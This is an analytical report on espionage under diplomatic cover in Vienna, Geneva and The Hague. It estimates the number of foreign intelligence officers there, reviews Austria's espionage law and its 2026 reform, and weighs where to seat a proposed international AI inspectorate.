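# Vienna, Geneva and The Hague as espionage hubs, and where to base an AI inspectorate

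## How diplomatic cover works and why seats of international organisations attract it

Vienna, Geneva and The Hague host many international organisations, and foreign intelligence officers work in all three cities. Many of these officers have diplomatic cover, which means that their government posts them as diplomats so the host state, the country where the organisation has its seat, cannot prosecute them. This matters when choosing or judging a seat for an AI inspectorate, a proposed international body that would check whether states and companies keep an agreement on AI. An inspectorate needs delegates, interpreters, lawyers and direct flights, and spies have operated for decades in the cities that offer all of these.

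### How the three cities became seats

The League of Nations settled in Geneva in 1920, and in 1946 the United Nations turned the League's buildings into its European office. The World Health Organization, the World Trade Organization and the UN's human rights and disarmament bodies now work nearby. States have their embassies to Switzerland in Bern, but in Geneva they keep permanent missions, which are diplomatic offices that deal with the organisations rather than the Swiss government.

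Austria declared itself neutral in 1955 and soon began seeking international organisations to host. In July 1957 it promised immunities for the founding meetings of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, under the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of Austria and the Preparatory Commission* (1957). The oil exporters' group OPEC moved to Vienna from Geneva in 1965, the UN opened a headquarters office there in 1980, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum of 57 states, later put its secretariat in the city. Austria's foreign minister says the country now hosts more than 40 international organisations, according to ABC News' *Austria tightens laws against spying to protect the international organizations it hosts* (2026).

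The Hague hosted peace conferences in 1899 and 1907, and international courts followed. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and genocide, is based there. So is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit chemical plants and stockpiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention specifies The Hague as the OPCW's seat, and the preamble to the OPCW's 1997 headquarters agreement with the Netherlands repeats this.

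International organisations rarely move their seats, so an AI inspectorate would probably stay in whichever city is chosen for it. The IAEA's treaty with Austria keeps its headquarters in Vienna unless the agency decides otherwise, and moving the OPCW would require changing a convention that nearly every state has joined.

### A post at an embassy

An intelligence officer has four main ways into such a city: a post at an embassy, a post at a permanent mission, a job on an organisation's own staff, and non-official cover, meaning a false private identity. The embassy post is the oldest, and its rules, set out in the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), are the model for much of the rest. Eileen Denza writes in her introduction of the same title, on the UN's legal website, that nearly every state belongs to the convention and that observance is high. States have good reason to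 observe it because each has its own diplomats abroad.

An intelligence service can send an officer to its country's embassy in Vienna as a second secretary. The host must approve an ambassador in advance and may ask to approve military attachés, but the sending state chooses its other staff freely. Under article 39, the officer's immunity starts when they enter the country to take up the post.

Article 3 lists a diplomat's tasks: to represent the sending state, protect its interests, negotiate, promote friendly relations, and find out "by all lawful means" what is happening in the host state and report it home. Much intelligence work looks the same, because diplomats and intelligence officers both routinely attend lunches, receptions and conference coffee breaks. The difference appears only when the officer starts paying someone for documents. Article 41 also requires diplomats to respect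 the host's laws and stay out of its internal affairs, and it bars them from using the embassy for purposes incompatible with a mission's functions.

Both articles depend on the host country's law, which is a weakness. Austria has mostly punished spying only when it harms Austria, so an officer who runs a source inside an international organisation based there may break no Austrian espionage law.

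If the police catch the officer anyway, Article 29 forbids them to arrest or detain him. Article 31 bars a criminal trial, and he need not even give evidence as a witness. Only the sending state can waive this immunity, and in an espionage case that state ordered the work. The same protection from arrest and criminal trial covers diplomats' families, unless they are nationals of the host state. It also covers the embassy's administrative and technical staff, such as cipher clerks, and their families, unless they are nationals or permanent residents of the host state.

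Police may not enter an embassy without the head of mission's consent, and nobody may open the diplomatic bag. An embassy needs the host's permission to install a radio transmitter, but the Convention has no matching rule for equipment that only receives. The Moscow Times' *Russia Quietly Expands Intelligence Hub in Vienna* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, describes a large dish on a Russian rooftop in Vienna that changed direction around the time of the Munich Security Conference in February and swung back afterwards. Article 41 arguably forbids using the premises this way, but an inspector could not go up to the roof to check.

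The host keeps the power to remove people. Under article 9 it may declare a diplomat persona non grata at any time, without giving reasons and even before the person arrives, and the sending state must then withdraw that person or end their work at the mission. If the sending state takes too long, the host may stop recognising the officer as a member of the mission, and the officer's immunity ends after a reasonable period for leaving. Article 11 lets the host limit the size of the whole embassy to what it considers "reasonable and normal" if the two states have not agreed on a number.

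After a posting ends, a former diplomat keeps immunity under article 39 only for acts performed as part of the mission's functions. It is debatable whether spying counts. Article 3 covers gathering information only by lawful means, but the officer was following a government's orders. The question seldom comes up, because by then the officer is at home.

### Permanent missions, staff jobs and false identities

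A posting to a permanent mission gives an intelligence officer the same personal protection as an embassy posting and makes it somewhat easier to enter the host country. Under the IAEA's 1957 headquarters agreement with Austria, permanent missions have the privileges of embassies, and their members have those of embassy staff of comparable rank. Austria must also ease the entry of every member state's representatives, grant their visas free of charge and as promptly as possible, and never refuse them entry because of their official work for the agency. It can make them leave only for abusing the right of residence, and only after consultations that are not required for ordinary embassy staff.

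Screening on arrival is also less thorough. Austria's court of audit, the Rechnungshof, examined safeguards against spying in three ministries in *IKS-Elemente der Spionageprävention im Innenministerium, Verteidigungsministerium und Außenministerium* (2026). The foreign ministry told the auditors that it consults the intelligence services on every incoming bilateral ambassador and military attaché. For other people, it only sometimes consults them before issuing a visa.

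The agreement includes a duty to waive immunity when it would obstruct justice, but the member state decides whether it would, so the duty is close to worthless against a state that is doing the spying. Delegates who come for a single meeting have more limited protection. Austria may not arrest them or seize their baggage, and their immunity from legal process covers what they say and do in their official role.

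Embassies and missions overlap in practice, because any embassy diplomat may also represent the sending state at an international organisation, and many states use one office in Vienna for both jobs. According to the Rechnungshof's table, the foreign ministry counted 1,769 staff at embassies, 430 at permanent missions and 198 at missions to the OSCE on 1 March 2025. Some of those counted as embassy staff surely work mainly on nuclear safeguards or drug control.

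An officer who takes a job inside the organisation gets much less protection but much better access. Under the *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* (1946), ordinary officials have only functional immunity, which covers what they say, write and do in their official capacity. Copying inspection files for a foreign government falls outside that capacity, so the host country can in principle arrest and try the person if its law makes the act a crime. The Secretary-General, who represents the organisation and not the government that receives the files, has the right and the duty to waive an official's immunity when it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

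Only the most senior officials have full diplomatic immunity. At the UN, these are the Secretary-General and the Assistant Secretaries-General. Similarly, the OPCW's Director-General has diplomatic status, while its staff have functional immunity. The Dutch foreign ministry reminds staff of hosted bodies, in Netherlands and You's *Protocol Guide for International organisations*, that their privileges exist for the organisation's benefit. The senior group is still sizeable in Vienna, where 512 of the 4,069 people at the UN's specialised bodies, about one in eight, counted as diplomats in March 2025.

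Non-official cover brings no immunity, so an intelligence officer who uses it can go to prison. But the officer is not on any diplomatic list and has no link to an embassy that counterintelligence services already watch. The Swiss Federal Intelligence Service (FIS) has found officers in Switzerland posing as business people, journalists and tourists, according to a 2025 report quoted by the news site Space War.

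Countries prefer different kinds of cover. In its *Lagebericht des Nachrichtendienstes des Bundes* (2026), an annual situation report, the FIS judges that China's stations at its missions in Switzerland are probably smaller than Russia's, and that China relies more on officers who travel under false identities. A host that watches only diplomats would therefore see more of Russia's spying than of China's, which is a drawback for a body that deals with AI.

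### Why officers gather where organisations sit

The most obvious reason seats of international organisations attract spies is the number of targets. The FIS gives it as a main cause of what it calls a very high espionage threat, and lists international organisations and the people around them, embassies, companies, universities, diaspora groups and journalists. Other countries have these too, but the *Lagebericht* places Switzerland among the states where they are most concentrated in Europe, and probably in the world. No published count supports that judgement, but a map makes it believable. In Vienna the IAEA shares a complex with several UN offices, and in The Hague the OPCW and Europol, the EU's police agency, are neighbours.

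The FIS reports that Russian officers posing as diplomats attend UN meetings in Geneva partly to look for people to recruit, and that a considerable part of Russia's activity in Switzerland targets other foreigners rather than the Swiss. Because so many delegates and missions are in one city, an officer can sit through a morning session, notice which delegate is bored, indebted or angry with their government, and invite that person to a reception at the mission the same evening. There, the officer can make contact and recruit in a protected setting.

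International organisations also give a state a reason to post more diplomats than its dealings with the host country require. In August 2026 the investigative outlet The Insider reported that Austria's official list included 117 Russian diplomats. The embassy had 48 of them, the mission to the OSCE had 22 and missions to other organisations had 47, so well over half were posted to organisations rather than to Austria. Russia is a major nuclear power with real business at the IAEA, so a large mission does not prove spying. But real business also makes good cover, and a host's foreign ministry will find it harder to judge how many people a safeguards delegation needs than how many a trade section needs. The Federal Intelligence Service's *Switzerland's Security 2023* (2023) places Switzerland among the European countries with the most Russian intelligence officers under diplomatic cover, and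 gives its role as a host of international organisations as part of the explanation.

Intelligence officers also use these cities to meet agents from other countries. A source in a third country's defence ministry takes a risk by meeting a foreign officer at home, where the local service knows the officer's face. A conference or a weekend away is enough to explain a trip to Geneva or Vienna, travel within the Schengen area involves few border checks, and the source's own counterintelligence service has no powers in either city. According to an older Swiss government report covered by Swissinfo, several states send travelling officers to Switzerland for single missions, and the target is often another European country.

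The FIS does not expect online recruitment to make diplomatic cover unnecessary. Russian services do recruit agents over the internet, but the FIS thinks a relationship built partly on meetings in person is closer and more trustworthy than one in which the agent usually doesn't see the handler's face.

Low risk also attracts spies to these cities. An officer with diplomatic status usually faces nothing worse than expulsion, while the risk to one without it depends on what the host's criminal law covers and how hard its police look. Some organisations in Vienna have long had spies in their delegations, according to *A Den of Spies*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima. The FIS says Russian services are rebuilding and expanding in Europe wherever nobody prevents them, which suggests that a host's conduct affects how many spies operate there.

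Some of these reasons apply in any city, because targets and missions follow an organisation wherever it goes. If an AI inspectorate opened in a capital with no history of espionage, its member states would still want permanent missions there, and some would give a few of the posts to intelligence officers. The risk of punishment, however, depends on the host country's laws and its willingness to use them.

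An inspectorate would also be an unusually valuable target. It would hold declarations from states and companies, perhaps listing data centres, stocks of chips and large training runs, which a rival could use to assess a country's AI capacity. An inspected government would want to see the inspectorate's findings before other members do, as well as any plans for the next visit. Inspectors would also learn technical secrets about how models work and how laboratories guard them, and the FIS reports that states are already competing for access to AI and trying to deny it to one another. The inspectorate would also hold the names of people who report violations. A leak could put them in personal danger, since the *Lagebericht* also describes foreign services in Switzerland acting against their own compatriots who live there.

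## Estimating how many foreign intelligence officers a city holds

A rough estimate is the number of people a state has posted to its missions in the city, multiplied by the share of them that a counterintelligence service believes to be intelligence officers. Most of the error comes from not knowing exactly which people each figure covers.

### Counting the posts

Foreign ministries keep lists of everyone who holds diplomatic privileges. Austria's list is unusually easy to use because the Rechnungshof Österreich published a breakdown of it in its June 2026 audit. On 1 March 2025, the main institutions in Austria had 8,199 staff with these privileges.

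| Workplace | Diplomats | Technical and administrative staff | Domestic staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embassies | 1,363 | 340 | 66 | 1,769 |
| Permanent missions | 350 | 71 | 9 | 430 |
| Missions to the OSCE | 179 | 18 | 1 | 198 |
| Observer missions | 51 | 12 | 1 | 64 |
| Consulates general | 2 | 11 | 2 | 15 |
| UN specialised organisations | 512 | 3,543 | 14 | 4,069 |
| Other international organisations | 170 | 1,481 | 3 | 1,654 |
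| Total | 2,627 | 5,476 | 96 | 8,199 |

Another 3,776 people had privileges as family members, which brings the total to nearly 12,000.

Embassies in Vienna had 1,363 diplomats, and the three kinds of mission to international organisations had 580. These offices also had 441 technical and administrative staff, who have similar protection from arrest and criminal trial. Across all states' missions, about 2,400 posts could therefore have given an intelligence officer strong legal protection. Most of them were in embassies, which any capital has. The 580 diplomats at the missions are closer to what Vienna adds by hosting international organisations, though that figure leaves out embassy diplomats who also serve as delegates.

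Russia assigns about twice the average share of its diplomats in Austria to posts at the organisations. In May 2024 the share was 59%, or 84 of 142 diplomats, according to figures that Schallenberg (2024), then foreign minister, gave parliament. In the audit, the share for all states together was about 30%.

The organisations themselves employed 5,723 people, about 70% of the total. The foreign ministry put every employee below the leading positions in the technical and administrative column, so a nuclear inspector may well be counted with payroll clerks. These jobs are the largest pool of possible cover, but a government can't appoint its own officers to them directly. It has to get a candidate through the organisation's hiring process or recruit someone who already works there.

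### The share that services suspect

The most useful published estimate of the share of diplomatic staff who work in intelligence comes from Switzerland. In 2023 Christian Dussey, then head of the Swiss intelligence service (FIS), said that Russia had roughly 220 diplomatic and technical-administrative staff in Bern and Geneva, and that at least a third of them were probably still working for Russian intelligence, as ThePrint reported. The foreign ministry counted 218, according to Swissinfo's *Russia poses the biggest espionage threat in Switzerland*. Euromaidan Press' *Switzerland is main hub for Russian spies, says Swiss intelligence service* (2024) put the number of officers at over 70. All three reports trace back to the FIS, and the 70 looks like a third of 218 rather than a separate count of suspects.

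Ukrinform's *Switzerland hosts largest number of Russian spies across Europe*, which relays a Bloomberg story, gives a slightly higher figure. A senior FIS official reportedly told a parliamentary committee that about 80 Russian agents were working in Switzerland, a fifth of all those in Europe. Eighty would be 37% of the 218 staff.

According to Swissinfo, two Swiss newspapers reported an older confidential assessment that put the share lower, at one in four Russian diplomats. The Swiss government had already written publicly of "well-founded suspicions" about more than a quarter of one unnamed state's diplomatic staff. The published figures don't show whether the rise from a quarter to a third came from Russia sending more officers or from the FIS recognising more of those already there.

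The FIS has since become vaguer. In its 2026 *Lagebericht des Nachrichtendienstes des Bundes* it writes that a few states each employ dozens of suspected officers in Switzerland, mostly under diplomatic, consular or technical-administrative cover. Russia has the most, the majority of them from the SVR, its civilian foreign intelligence service. The espionage chapter gives no share for any country, so a current estimate still has to rely on a figure from 2023 or 2024.

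Austria's DSN ranks foreign stations by size without counting the officers. Its annual report, *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025* (2026), describes Russia's posts in Austria as one of the world's largest "legal residencies", meaning intelligence stations hidden inside official missions. All three main Russian services send officers there. The DSN also calls Iran's embassy in Vienna one of Tehran's largest in Europe and a base for Iranian intelligence work across western and central Europe. The nearest thing to an Austrian estimate of the share of diplomats who spy comes from the members of parliament whose question Schallenberg was answering. They wrote that, according to experts, about a third of diplomatic staff were spies. He neither confirmed nor disputed this.

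A comparable estimate for The Hague would need a dated staff list for one mission and a figure from the AIVD or the MIVD for the share of staff who are intelligence officers. Both agencies published their 2025 annual reports in April 2026. The Swiss share could be used in place of a Dutch one, but the Swiss and Austrian figures provide no substitute for the staff list.

### Working through the estimate

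According to Schallenberg's answer, Russia's mission to the international organisations in Vienna had 42 diplomats and 38 technical and administrative staff in May 2024. The table applies a low share of a quarter and a high share of a third to that mission, and then to larger groups of Russian staff. No service has published a share of a half, but the FIS said "at least" a third, so the last column uses a half to let a cautious planner see the effect of a higher share.

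| Russian staff | People | A quarter | A third | A half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna mission to organisations, diplomats only | 42 | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| Vienna mission to organisations, diplomats and technical staff | 80 | 20 | 27 | 40 |
| All missions in Austria, diplomats and technical staff | 258 | 65 | 86 | 129 |
| Bern and Geneva together, diplomats and technical staff | 218 | 55 | 73 | 109 |

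Using a third instead of a quarter raises each estimate by a third. Adding the technical staff nearly doubles the estimate for the Vienna mission. Dussey's share covered both diplomatic and technical staff, while the Austrian members of parliament wrote only about diplomatic staff, so "about a third" can mean 14 officers or 27 at the same mission. News reports often hide this difference by calling everyone on the list a diplomat. Anyone who uses a share should first check which staff it covers.

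Estimates also depend on the date. Schallenberg warned that staff numbers can change several times a week, so comparing two days can mislead. Russia had 161 diplomats in Austria at the start of 2022, 142 in May 2024 and, by The Insider's count, 117 in August 2026, a fall of 27% since the start of 2022. *Austria Is Strengthening Its Defences Against russian Cyberattacks, Disinformation, and Espionage* (2026), from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, cites an Austrian foreign ministry figure of 23% for the fall in Russian diplomatic staff since 2022 but doesn't give the starting number. A third of the diplomats would have been 54 people in early 2022 and 39 in August 2026.

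A mission's staff turns over faster than its size changes. Between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and May 2024, 110 staff left Russia's missions in Austria and 80 new ones arrived. If an intelligence service assessed individual staff in 2023 to estimate what share were intelligence officers, many of those people may since have gone home. Using that share today assumes that Russia replaces intelligence officers with other officers and ordinary diplomats with other diplomats. This is plausible, because Russian intelligence probably doesn't give up good cover posts willingly, but outsiders can't verify it.

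The published totals don't show how the 218 Russian staff were divided between Bern and Geneva. If half of them worked in Geneva, the low and high shares would give 27 to 36 officers there. If three-quarters did, the range would be 41 to 55. Asking the Swiss foreign ministry for the split would improve the Geneva estimate more than debating which share to use. The national total is still relevant because an officer from the embassy in Bern can reach Geneva by train in about two hours.

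In The Hague, embassies and international organisations are in the same city, so this problem mostly disappears. If the Swiss shares applied there, a hypothetical mission with 60 accredited staff would have 15 to 20 intelligence officers. An estimate for the whole city would require an actual list of accredited staff.

If the 80 Russian officers in Switzerland are a fifth of the European total, Russia has about 400 on the continent, and the 65 to 86 estimated for Austria would be roughly another fifth. That fits the DSN's description of one of the world's largest residencies. It is also broadly consistent with a Financial Times report, cited by Swissinfo, that Russia runs almost a third of its European operations from Geneva and Vienna, although that figure counts operations rather than officers. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different dates and partly from the same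 service. It supports an estimate of several dozen Russian officers under diplomatic cover in Vienna, but probably nothing more exact.

### Who is missing from the estimate

The services that supply the shares have a stake in how high they are. A service that has to justify its budget may be tempted to include doubtful cases, and in the *Lagebericht* chapter on its own work, the FIS begins passage after passage with "Switzerland needs the FIS because". But governments also have reasons to keep the number low, since they want to attract organisations and stay on good terms with the states concerned, and the DSN warns that espionage run from Austrian soil could damage the country's reputation. It isn't obvious which pressure is stronger. The names of the officers counted are secret, so outsiders can't check the shares.

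Agreement between two services is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the Swiss and Austrian services suspect the same person, one may have got the name from the other. The Swiss service, the FIS, received 13,308 reports from foreign partner services in 2025, across all its areas of work.

Most of the published numbers concern Russia, and applying the Russian share to other countries can give badly wrong estimates. Austria's foreign ministry told Parliament that China's embassy in Vienna had 36 diplomats and 10 technical and administrative staff. At the Russian share of a quarter to a third, 12 to 15 of them would be intelligence officers. Since China seems to rely less than Russia on diplomatic cover, this is probably too high for the embassy and too low for Chinese intelligence in the city as a whole. Applying a third to all 1,943 diplomats at embassies and missions in Austria would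 give about 650 officers, but that figure means very little because many small states have only a handful of diplomats in Vienna, and perhaps no officers among them.

These estimates almost entirely omit allied services. The United States had 170 diplomats and 121 technical and administrative staff in bilateral posts in Austria in 2022, according to the ministry's figures for the Austrian Parliament. That was more people than Russia had at all its missions in the country two years later. Neither the FIS nor the DSN estimates what share of the American staff are intelligence officers. If only a tenth were, there would be 29, more than the high estimate for Russia's mission to the international organisations. The FIS acknowledges, without naming them, that some states use their services against economic competitors and even military allies. An AI inspectorate that examined American companies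 would obviously interest the American government, so counting only hostile officers would understate how many governments were trying to read its files.

The Austrian members of parliament treated Russia's large technical staff as a sign of higher risk. Russia had 82 technical and administrative staff for every 100 diplomats in May 2024, compared with 25 across all embassies in the audit and 28 at the Chinese embassy. The DSN says the SVR runs stations in Vienna that intercept electronic signals, and these need people to operate them. But the American figure was 71, so a high ratio may be typical of large powers that bring their own guards, drivers and technicians. A host country can use the ratio to decide which embassies to examine, but can't identify individual officers from it.

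A staff list also misses people under non-official cover. The FIS says that officers and agents visit Switzerland for short periods, in addition to the dozens it suspects are at the missions. The DSN describes "illegals", Russian officers who live for years under an invented biography with no visible link to Russia, and proxies, who belong to no service but carry out tasks for one, often for money. It says Russian services began using proxies more after European governments expelled many Russian diplomats. The fall from 161 to 117 Russian diplomats in Austria therefore doesn't show that Russian espionage there fell by the same amount.

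Finally, the estimate leaves out recruited employees of the organisations themselves. If one in 200 of their 5,723 staff in Austria passed information to a foreign government, that would be 29 people, about as many as the high estimate for Russia's whole mission to the organisations. The one in 200 is invented, and a real figure would be very hard to obtain. Recruited employees could do an inspectorate more damage than the officers who recruited them, because they would already have access to its records. Before choosing a city, its planners can at least count the employees who could open a company's declaration or see the date of the next inspection, and reduce that number.

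## Austria's espionage law and its reform

If a foreign intelligence service recruits an inspector in Vienna, Austria can prosecute the inspector only if the spying is a crime under Austrian law. Two sections of Austria's Criminal Code deal with intelligence services, but section 256 requires harm to Austria and section 319 covers only military intelligence. Neither section names the organisations Austria hosts among the possible victims. On 11 November 2026 the government presented a bill that would name them.

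### The two offences

Section 256 applies to anyone who sets up or runs a secret intelligence service "to the detriment of the Republic of Austria", or who supports one in any way. The penalty is six months to five years in prison, according to *§ 256 StGB Geheimer Nachrichtendienst zum Nachteil Österreichs* on JUSLINE, an online database of Austrian law. The criminal code doesn't define espionage. The ministries that the Rechnungshof Österreich audited understand it as using intelligence methods to obtain unknown, protected information.

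The offence is narrow because the spying must be to Austria's detriment. A foreign officer who buys Austrian army plans clearly harms Austria. If the same officer buys a schedule of nuclear inspections from an IAEA clerk, the obvious victim is the agency, and a prosecutor must show that the purchase also harmed Austria.

Section 319 makes it an offence to set up, run or support a military intelligence service inside Austria for a foreign power or an intergovernmental body, whatever the service's target and whether or not it harms Austria. The maximum sentence is two years, according to JUSLINE's *§ 319 StGB Militärischer Nachrichtendienst für einen fremden Staat*. A station of Russia's SVR seems to fall outside the section because the SVR is a civilian service. Austria's governing parties evidently agree, since their programme for 2025 to 2029 includes extending section 319 to civilian services.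 However, it isn't clear whether "military" describes the service or the information it collects, so a civilian officer who asks about tanks might be committing an offence.

Both sections are part of the Criminal Code of 1974, which took effect in 1975, and section 319 hasn't changed since. The Justice Ministry's reading of what harms Austria under section 256 relies partly on a Supreme Court ruling of 20 April 1956, issued about six months after Austria declared its neutrality. An earlier law must therefore have contained a similar offence.

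Section 256 seems to be so narrow because it is in the code's chapter on *Landesverrat*, or treason, and a treason chapter normally protects only the state that enacts it. Neutrality probably explains more about section 319. During the Cold War, a neutral country had good reason to stop both blocs from running military intelligence on its territory, and less reason to police what their diplomats learned about each other's politics. This explanation is an inference from the wording and the dates.

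In 2021 Austria raised the penalty in section 256 but did not change the definition of the offence. A cabinet paper from the federal chancellery lists the higher penalty among the changes made when the BVT, the old domestic intelligence agency, was replaced. Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the official explanations of that year's draft, give international requirements and the events around the BVT as reasons for the whole package. The new penalty took effect on 1 December 2021, when the DSN started work. The old maximum can't have been more than three years, because the Supreme Court still called the offence a *Vergehen* in 1999, a class of less serious crimes that excludes intentional offences with a maximum above three years.

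### What the courts count as harm

The Supreme Court set its main test in OGH (1982), which held that section 256 doesn't require anyone to betray a state secret. It is enough that the information passed to a foreign service violates "concrete and vital interests" of Austria. This helps prosecutors, since even an unclassified list of names may qualify. But the test also sets a high bar for harm, and a defence lawyer can argue that a few copied pages from an international organisation don't threaten any vital Austrian interest.

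A later case shows how hard it can be to convict an officer. Milan J. was a third secretary at Czechoslovakia's embassy in Vienna until June 1990. Prosecutors accused him of working there for the StB, the communist secret service, from late 1986 to late 1989. They alleged that he ran a source named Josef M., the sexton of Vienna's Karlskirche, who reported on Czech émigrés, including Catholics and signatories of the human rights manifesto Charter 77, and on Austrians who helped them. Milan J. allegedly added what he learned in his own conversations as a diplomat and sent the reports to Prague in the diplomatic mail.

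A court had already convicted the sexton in separate proceedings, but a Vienna jury acquitted the officer in October 1998. The Supreme Court rejected the prosecutors' appeal in OGH (1999).

The acquittal doesn't establish that spying on émigrés is legal. The jury answered no to the main question, and the Supreme Court considered only whether the judge had instructed it properly. Those instructions were fairly favourable to the prosecution. The judge told the jury that the existence of the secret service had to be harmful to Austria, but that each individual report did not, and that occasional work for a service could count as support. The accused also had to act with at least conditional intent, which in Austrian law means seriously considering it possible that the elements of the offence are present and accepting this.

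The prosecutors complained that the judge hadn't explained the "mosaic theory", which holds that many harmless reports can add up to a harmful picture. The Supreme Court replied that the theory isn't an element of the offence and that the judge didn't have to explain case law to the jury. The theory matters to an inspectorate because a visitor list, a hotel booking and an equipment order could together reveal the next inspection.

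The Supreme Court also didn't discuss diplomatic immunity in its decision, although the accused had been a diplomat throughout the period in the charge. The decision therefore doesn't resolve whether a former diplomat keeps immunity for spying, but it shows that Austrian prosecutors have brought such a case to a verdict, more than eight years after the posting ended.

A 1992 ruling by Austria's administrative court, summarised on gesetzefinden.at, another legal database, shows the law's limits more clearly. German prosecutors had charged a foreigner living in Austria with spending 16 years spying on West Germany for another power, and the Austrian authorities wanted to ban him from the country. The court found that spying on West Germany wasn't a crime in Austria. Section 319 didn't apply either, because nothing in the file suggested that he had worked for that power's intelligence service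 in Austria.

The authorities had also argued that letting the man stay would damage other countries' trust in Austria. The court rejected this because Austrian law didn't allow his extradition for such an offence anyway. The ruling concerned a residence ban rather than a criminal conviction, and it came before Austria joined the EU. Still, its reasoning makes it hard to argue that spying on a friendly country also harms Austria.

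### Whether spying on an organisation in Vienna is legal

News reports often describe espionage in Austria as legal. Vindobona's *Is the End of Vienna as a "Spy Haven" in Sight?* (2026), for instance, says that people who spied on the UN, the OSCE or EU authorities from Vienna "went unpunished". ABC News is more careful and reports that the law explicitly bans only espionage against Austria.

The DSN and the Abwehramt, the army's counterintelligence office, told the auditors that prosecutors had read the law's phrase "to the detriment of the Republic of Austria" too narrowly and that investigations had ended as a result. The audit does not include the number of dropped cases or a reply from prosecutors. Prosecutors might well answer that the 1982 test is narrow and that the services should ask parliament to change it.

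The Justice Ministry sided with the services in a decree of December 2024. It argued that spying can violate Austria's concrete and vital interests if it damages, or could damage, the country's political, military or economic relations with other states. One example was a secret service operating in Austria against another EU member state.

The decree applied similar reasoning to international organisations. If foreign services spy on them in Vienna, Austria may lose its reputation as a safe seat. Organisations might then leave, and new ones might choose another country. This would hurt Austria's foreign policy and prosperity, since the organisations create jobs and bring in money.

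This is a sensible explanation of why Austria should care, but a court might not accept it as an interpretation of the existing offence. Vienna has been known as a capital of espionage since the Cold War, as Foreign Minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger acknowledged when she presented the bill, yet dozens of organisations have stayed there. A defence lawyer could ask which of them had ever left because of spies. The ministry could reply that damage to the reputation is enough, whether or not anyone leaves. But the Supreme Court required a violation of vital interests. Courts are rightly reluctant to stretch a criminal law against the accused, and the decree leaves the final decision to them.

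The auditors also list unlawful access to a computer system, interception of data and misuse of passwords or hacking tools as offences relevant to cyber-espionage. These offences protect an organisation's network whether or not the spying harms Austria. Section 319 covers military intelligence services, such as Russia's GRU, when they operate on Austrian territory.

Austria has no offence written for spying on a hosted organisation, and a prosecution under section 256 would depend on an argument that the ministry made only in 2024. The common claim overstates this gap. The gap is widest when an officer of a civilian intelligence service pays an employee to copy documents by hand or from a computer the employee is allowed to use, because this involves neither a break-in nor a military intelligence service. This is also one of the most likely ways to spy on an inspectorate.

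### How the reform reached its present form

On 29 March 2023, members of parliament led by Stephanie Krisper proposed a very short amendment to section 256. Their motion, Parlament's *3267/A XXVII. GP* (2023), would have added "a foreign state or an international organisation" to the possible victims and kept the same penalty. The wording was very broad because it drew no line between friendly and hostile states. It would have covered a Western officer who ran a source against Russia from Vienna as well as a Russian officer who ran one against Germany.

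The justice minister announced a similar plan in 2024, but the government didn't agree on a law before that year's election. According to Vindobona, the conservative ÖVP had tied the espionage reform to police surveillance of messaging apps. Parliament approved the surveillance law in summer 2025, which removed that obstacle.

A new coalition of the ÖVP, the social democratic SPÖ and the liberal NEOS had meanwhile put a wider espionage law in its programme. It also wanted to punish civilians who betray military secrets. Its plan to extend section 319 to civilian intelligence services would have been especially far-reaching, because the section applies whoever the target is. Taken literally, the extended section would have made every foreign civilian intelligence station in Austria illegal, including those of friendly countries.

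The Justice Ministry's draft was dated 9 March 2026, according to Vindobona, which relied on the weekly *Falter*. It already contained a wider definition of detriment and a new section 319a, which set a prison term of six months to five years for spying on international organisations based in Austria. The draft also covered people who volunteer for small espionage jobs. The trial of Egisto Ott, a former BVT official whom prosecutors accused of spying for Russia, had made the subject more urgent. On 10 April a member of parliament's upper house complained about having to learn of the draft from a newspaper (Bundesrat, 2026).

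Then the bill stalled again. News.at's *Spionagegesetz lässt auf sich warten* (2026), a news agency report from August, cites government sources who said that the coalition had tied the bill to a law on the powers of the military intelligence services. The defence ministry said only that the two laws were related. Bargaining over surveillance or intelligence powers thus delayed the protection of international organisations twice, even though few politicians seem to have opposed the protection itself.

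The cabinet finally sent out a bill by Justice Minister Anna Sporrer on 11 November 2026. It contains these main changes:

| Conduct | Law in force | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Spying to the detriment of Austria | Six months to five years | Up to ten years |
| Spying on EU bodies or organisations based in Austria | No separate offence | Section 319a, up to five years |
| Recruiting an agent, or letting oneself be recruited | No separate offence | Separate offences |

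News.at's *Regierung verschärft Spionagegesetz* (2026) adds that penalties would also rise for cybercrime connected with foreign services. The SPÖ's *Spione müssen mit der vollen Härte des Rechtsstaats rechnen* (2026) says sabotage for a foreign power would become punishable too. The November reports give the five-year maximum for section 319a but not the six-month minimum from the March draft.

The bill went out for public consultation and still needs parliament's approval. If it passes, it should take effect in mid-February 2027, according to Bayer's *Schlapphüte in Österreich* (2026). Acts committed before then will still fall under the old law, because European human rights law forbids retroactive punishment.

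### The dispute over journalists and whistleblowers

The Freedom Party (FPÖ), a right-wing opposition party, attacked the plan on the day of the cabinet meeting, before it had seen any text. In the FPÖ's *Regierung darf Kampf gegen Spionage nicht für Angriff auf Meinungsfreiheit* (2026), two of its members of parliament demanded a guarantee that exposing corruption wouldn't count as passing on information to the detriment of the EU or the World Health Organization. They said they didn't want to permit WikiLeaks-style mass leaks.

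The party's objections became more specific once the text was published. In the FPÖ's *Nicht echte Spione, sondern Oppositionelle, Aufdecker, Regierungs-und EU-Kritiker* (2026), its justice spokesman Harald Stefan quotes the new definition in section 256, under which an act would be to Austria's detriment if it could endanger the country's "reputation", "security", "prosperity" or "other concrete and significant interests". Stefan argues that "reputation" and "prosperity" are too vague to meet the constitutional requirement that criminal laws be definite.

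He has a point about the definition's breadth. Good journalism about a corruption scandal harms a country's reputation, and an accurate report on a failing bank may harm its prosperity. The definition also lowers the Supreme Court's test by replacing "vital" interests with "significant" ones and by requiring prosecutors to show only that the act could have endangered an interest, not that it violated one. But the word "other" suggests that harm to reputation or prosperity must itself be concrete and significant, so a passing embarrassment shouldn't be enough. Much of the idea also comes from the 2024 decree, which already relied on Austria's reputation and prosperity.

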